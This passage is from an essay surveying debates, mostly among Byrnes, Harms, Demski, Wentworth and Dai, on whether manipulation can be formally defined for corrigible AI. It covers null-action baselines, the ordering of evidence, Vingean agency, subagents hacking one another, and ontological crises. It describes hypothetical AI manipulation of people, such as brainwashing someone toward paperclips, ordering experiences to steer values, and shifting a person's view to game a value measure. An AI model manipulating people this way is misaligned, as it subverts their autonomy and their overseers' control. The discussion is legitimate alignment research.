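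Consent in advance has a similar problem. People who consent to therapy or coaching sometimes conclude later that the therapist or coach manipulated them. Byrnes thinks that relying on human judgement means giving up on a True Name, and worries that an AI with its own goals could slowly shift that judgement too.

### Comparison with an AI that does nothing

A more formal substitute compares a person's values after the AI acts with what they would have been if it had done nothing. Max Harms suggested this in 2024 as a stopgap. Byrnes objects that it penalizes good advice as well as manipulation.

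Suppose someone has a 20% chance of coming to care about farm animals if the AI does nothing, and a 70% chance if it recommends an accurate book. Recommending a misleading film would also raise the chance to 70%. Both actions shift the probability by 50 percentage points, so the measure penalizes them equally. The AI would get the same penalty for protecting the person from a propagandist who would have shifted the probability by that amount.

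Byrnes also objected that any true fact can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the penalty applies only to changes in what people value for its own sake. The AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plans, but it shouldn't tell them harrowing stories that change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes conceded that the objection might be overstated, but had no idea how to give a brain-like AI a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction. Harms agreed that the stopgap is bad, because it discourages even a conversation about the history of philosophy that the person would be glad to have had.

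The baseline could instead be what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but asks whether such reflection has a definite result and whether people would stay sane long enough to reach it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) reports a complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, a simplified setting in which a person may switch an AI off. The agent has five separate goals in strict order of priority: deference, preserving access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact and a limited reward for its task. This is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can formalize corrigibility in any setting. The result is weaker evidence about conversation with real people, because an AI can change someone's values using only true statements. The low-impact goal extends attainable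 utility preservation, a measure Byrnes rejects because it treats agents as free to choose and so ignores what causes their choices.

### An AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting

Another substitute would let the AI inform people as long as it doesn't steer them towards any particular desire. Byrnes says this fits ordinary intuitions well, but rejects it because advanced AI is meant to help people understand important and surprising discoveries. To do that, it has to notice where people are confused and look for better explanations. It can't do this without caring what they end up believing, and beliefs affect desires.

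A commenter proposed that the AI aim for people to understand the evidence fully, without aiming at what they conclude from it. This seems better than silence or indifference, but it leaves open what evidence to present and in what order. Another commenter's example concerns how much a person values cats relative to dogs. Suppose the first experience the AI arranges shifts this by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on, towards whichever animal the experience favours. With three experiences that favour cats followed by three that favour dogs, the total shift is

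1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 − 1/16 − 1/32 − 1/64 ≈ 0.77

towards cats. With the order reversed, the same six experiences shift the person by 0.77 towards dogs. The AI withholds nothing in either case, yet its choice of order decides the outcome.

The commenter used the example to explain an idea from ARC's report on latent knowledge. The AI would take an action only if the person's future selves, across all the actions it might have taken, would on the whole approve. Most of these selves would never have seen a brilliantly persuasive advertisement for paperclips. They would be appalled to learn that it led to a world full of paperclips, so the AI would not show it. In the cats and dogs case, weighting the future selves symmetrically would leave the person's values about where they started. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the commenter expected the method to fail for very superintelligent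 AIs.

### Predictable ends by unpredictable means

The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Vingean reflection* that its programmers didn't know which moves it would make but had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would search effectively for ways to do so. Abram Demski (2022), in *Vingean agency*, bases a notion of agency on this combination and names it after the writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. Alice is an agent in this sense for Bob if Bob can predict what she will achieve better than how she will achieve it.

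Entropy can roughly quantify this. A spectator who considers eight moves equally likely has 3 bits of uncertainty about the next move. If that spectator gives the computer a 99% chance of winning, their uncertainty about the result is only about 0.08 bits. A spectator who can run the program in advance has no uncertainty about either. For that second spectator, the Vingean agency disappears, and Demski says the same would happen if Bob became smarter than Alice.

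The definition resembles the everyday picture of free will but doesn't include an uncaused cause. Unpredictability depends on both the agent and the observer, so it doesn't have to be a mysterious property of the agent. Byrnes grants that the notion may be rigorously definable, but says it doesn't detect manipulation. If an AI brainwashes someone into wanting paperclips, and the person then invents a clever plan to make them, observers can still predict the end better than the means, so the person is as much a Vingean agent as before.

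Demski replied with an idea from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, the reflection principle:

P(A | my future probability for A is p) = p

Someone who learns that a week of careful study would leave them 90% confident in A should be 90% confident now. The principle doesn't apply to changes that people expect will make their opinions worse, such as getting drunk or forgetting what they had for lunch. Demski calls a change *legitimate* if it respects the principle, and treats changes of preference the same way. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would want more of it afterwards, because they don't regard that change as legitimate.

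This handles the brainwashing case better than Vingean agency does. But if the person's own trust were the whole test, a cult member who completely trusted the leader would pass. Demski leaves open what makes a change legitimate and expects the answer to be as complex as human values, so legitimacy is not yet the short formula that a True Name was supposed to be.

### What happened to temperature

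Byrnes considers an analogy with temperature that favours Demski. Temperature is also useful because people know so little about individual molecules, and an observer who knew everything could track each particle instead. Physicists didn't abandon temperature when they learned this. A commenter on Demski's post made the same point about a helium balloon. Its rise can be explained by the densities of the gases or by adding up the forces of all the molecules, and the second explanation doesn't show that density was an illusion.

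Part of the reason temperature survived is that it doesn't depend entirely on ignorance. In a dilute gas, the average kinetic energy of a molecule's motion through space is

½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT

where m is the molecule's mass, ⟨v²⟩ its average squared speed and k Boltzmann's constant. An observer who knows every velocity doesn't need T, but can calculate it and will agree with everyone else's thermometer.

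Other thermal facts do depend on what the observer knows. In Leo Szilard's 1929 thought experiment, a box at room temperature contains a single molecule. Someone who knows which half the molecule is in can insert a wall, let the molecule push against it, and extract up to kT ln 2 of work, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Without that knowledge, they can't reliably extract any. Usable energy is still a coherent concept, because one formula covers both cases.

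Agency therefore doesn't become a confused concept merely because people look less like free agents to a better predictor. Designers could define it relative to a fixed observer, such as an ordinary person, so that the definition stays the same as the AI learns more. In a similar example from Demski, someone who knows exactly how ants find food can still take a more naive view and predict simply that they will find it.

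The comparison with temperature is less encouraging for manipulation. Physicists could show how temperature depends on the molecules, and different thermometers agreed. Nobody has a comparable formula for the difference between changing someone's mind well and changing it badly, and a fixed observer would still need one. Manipulation may instead be replaced by several concepts that each cover part of it. Deception seems the easiest of these to define, and harmfully changing a person's basic values the hardest.

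### Parts that must not subvert one another

Wentworth gave a different kind of reply in the comments on Byrnes's essay, starting from the assumption that general intelligence is, or at least can be, recursive. On this view, a mind solves a hard problem by dividing it into subproblems and handing each to another instance of its general problem-solver.

Suppose one part of a mind is working on subgoal A and another on subgoal B. The first could make faster progress by overwriting B with A, so that both worked on A. A mind whose parts kept doing this could not solve complicated problems, so any general intelligence built from such parts must have something that stops them from hacking or manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural solution that different minds converge on, and that people may already use it without understanding it. This guess resembles the natural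 abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns how minds work instead of how they describe the world.

Byrnes tested the idea with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and needs a wet wool sweater dry in ten minutes. The hottest dryer setting would do it but would shrink the sweater, and the part of the mind that handles drying doesn't respond by deleting the wish to look nice. Byrnes attributes this to the mind having no separate parts of this kind. A person thinking about drying a sweater keeps the evening's plans in the background, just as a person looking at one corner of a large painting still interprets it in the context of the whole.

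Wentworth answered that deleting the wish wouldn't help dry the sweater, and that the real danger is that the drying task will take attention away from the other goal. People become absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for, just as they overlook inconsistencies in a large painting. Byrnes agreed that this happens, but said that people later notice they missed their real goal and learn from it. Similarly, an AI would keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and learn from violating them, which Byrnes calls the obvious default plan.

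A third participant defended Wentworth's point even for a mind that works on one thing at a time. Someone who needs to buy food may tie a string around a finger as a reminder, but they don't consider making themselves vomit to become hungrier and buy more. Something separates acceptable ways of influencing one's later self from unacceptable ones, whether or not the mind has modules.

Wentworth admits that the argument is "frustratingly non-constructive", because it implies that a solution exists without describing one. Such arguments can be valuable. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that codes exist that transmit data almost without error at any rate below a channel's capacity, and engineers spent decades looking for practical codes that came close to that limit. But Shannon had defined exactly what a good code must do, whereas Wentworth's argument includes no such definition of non-manipulation.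 It therefore establishes only that working minds of this kind have some arrangement that is good enough for their own parts.

There may also be many such arrangements. One commenter suggested giving each part a restricted problem, so that a trip planner can choose "turn left at the light" but cannot choose to brainwash the rest of the mind. The commenter thought people probably don't divide problems so cleanly and instead occasionally check their progress against the larger goal. Either method would explain how a mind's parts keep working together without requiring a general concept of manipulation. The argument for convergence needs a reason why all capable minds would choose the same arrangement, and Wentworth offers this part only as a guess.

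Even a convergent solution might not carry over to people. When a mind assigns a subgoal to one of its parts, there is a fact about what it assigned, and any change that the assigning part didn't authorize counts as subversion. Nobody assigned people their goals, and they want some of those goals to change as they learn. Byrnes makes a related point in reply to the idea that an AI could learn what manipulation is by protecting itself from it. An AI that wants paperclips will resist anything that would make it stop wanting them, but it has no experience of being unsure what it wants or of hoping to find out in the right way.

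### What to want when a concept refers to nothing

If a more accurate world model has no concept corresponding to manipulation, it isn't obvious why anyone should still want to avoid manipulation. Byrnes raises this question but postpones the answer, pointing to an older discussion. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house. A prankster replaces its world model of coins, furniture and people with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function takes a list of objects as input but receives particles. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

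Dai thinks people are in a similar position. In everyday thinking, pain is like a label attached to a person, and selfishness means treating the object labelled "self" differently from other objects. Physics contains no such labels. People avoid the crash by keeping their old ontology and adding a few rules for when to consult physics. Dai doubts this will keep working in a future where someone might have a vast number of copies or merge into a group mind.

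The usual example of someone who survives such a crisis is a believer who loses their faith in God. Dai considers this a mild case, since the believer removes one kind of entity and keeps the rest. A commenter replied that it could be severe for someone who derived every duty from God's will, and suggested that such a person could do what God *would* want if God existed. We could repair the concept of manipulation the same way, by treating people as though they had uncaused wills. But this fiction doesn't settle the hard cases. For example, when a persuasive argument changes what someone wants, we still can't tell whether their will accepted the argument or was overridden by it.

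Another suggestion in the discussion is that people's values already refer to the real world. The world produces a person's mental map, and the person judges what is on the map, so the two steps together assign a value to states of the world. This avoids the crash, but the value then depends on how the person sees the world. An AI could raise it by changing the person's view without improving anything else, which is the kind of influence a definition of manipulation was supposed to rule out.

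Dai takes seriously the possibility that there is no solution. Evolution put human world models together haphazardly, so perhaps no translation is principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness, and some degree of nihilism would then be justified. One commenter thought there were instead too many solutions, because requiring the robot to keep collecting coins in its old house rules out very few translations.

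The commenter's diagnosis seems more accurate for manipulation. People agree about clear cases such as Bob's lie, but many definitions fit those cases and still give different answers about the pig stories or the order of the cat and dog experiences. Choosing among them is partly a value judgement, as it was for carbon-14 and the chimpanzee. The robot's owner can check a new translation by seeing whether the robot still brings back coins, but people have no equally independent check on a definition of manipulation. An AI that had already changed their values might also have changed which definition they accept.
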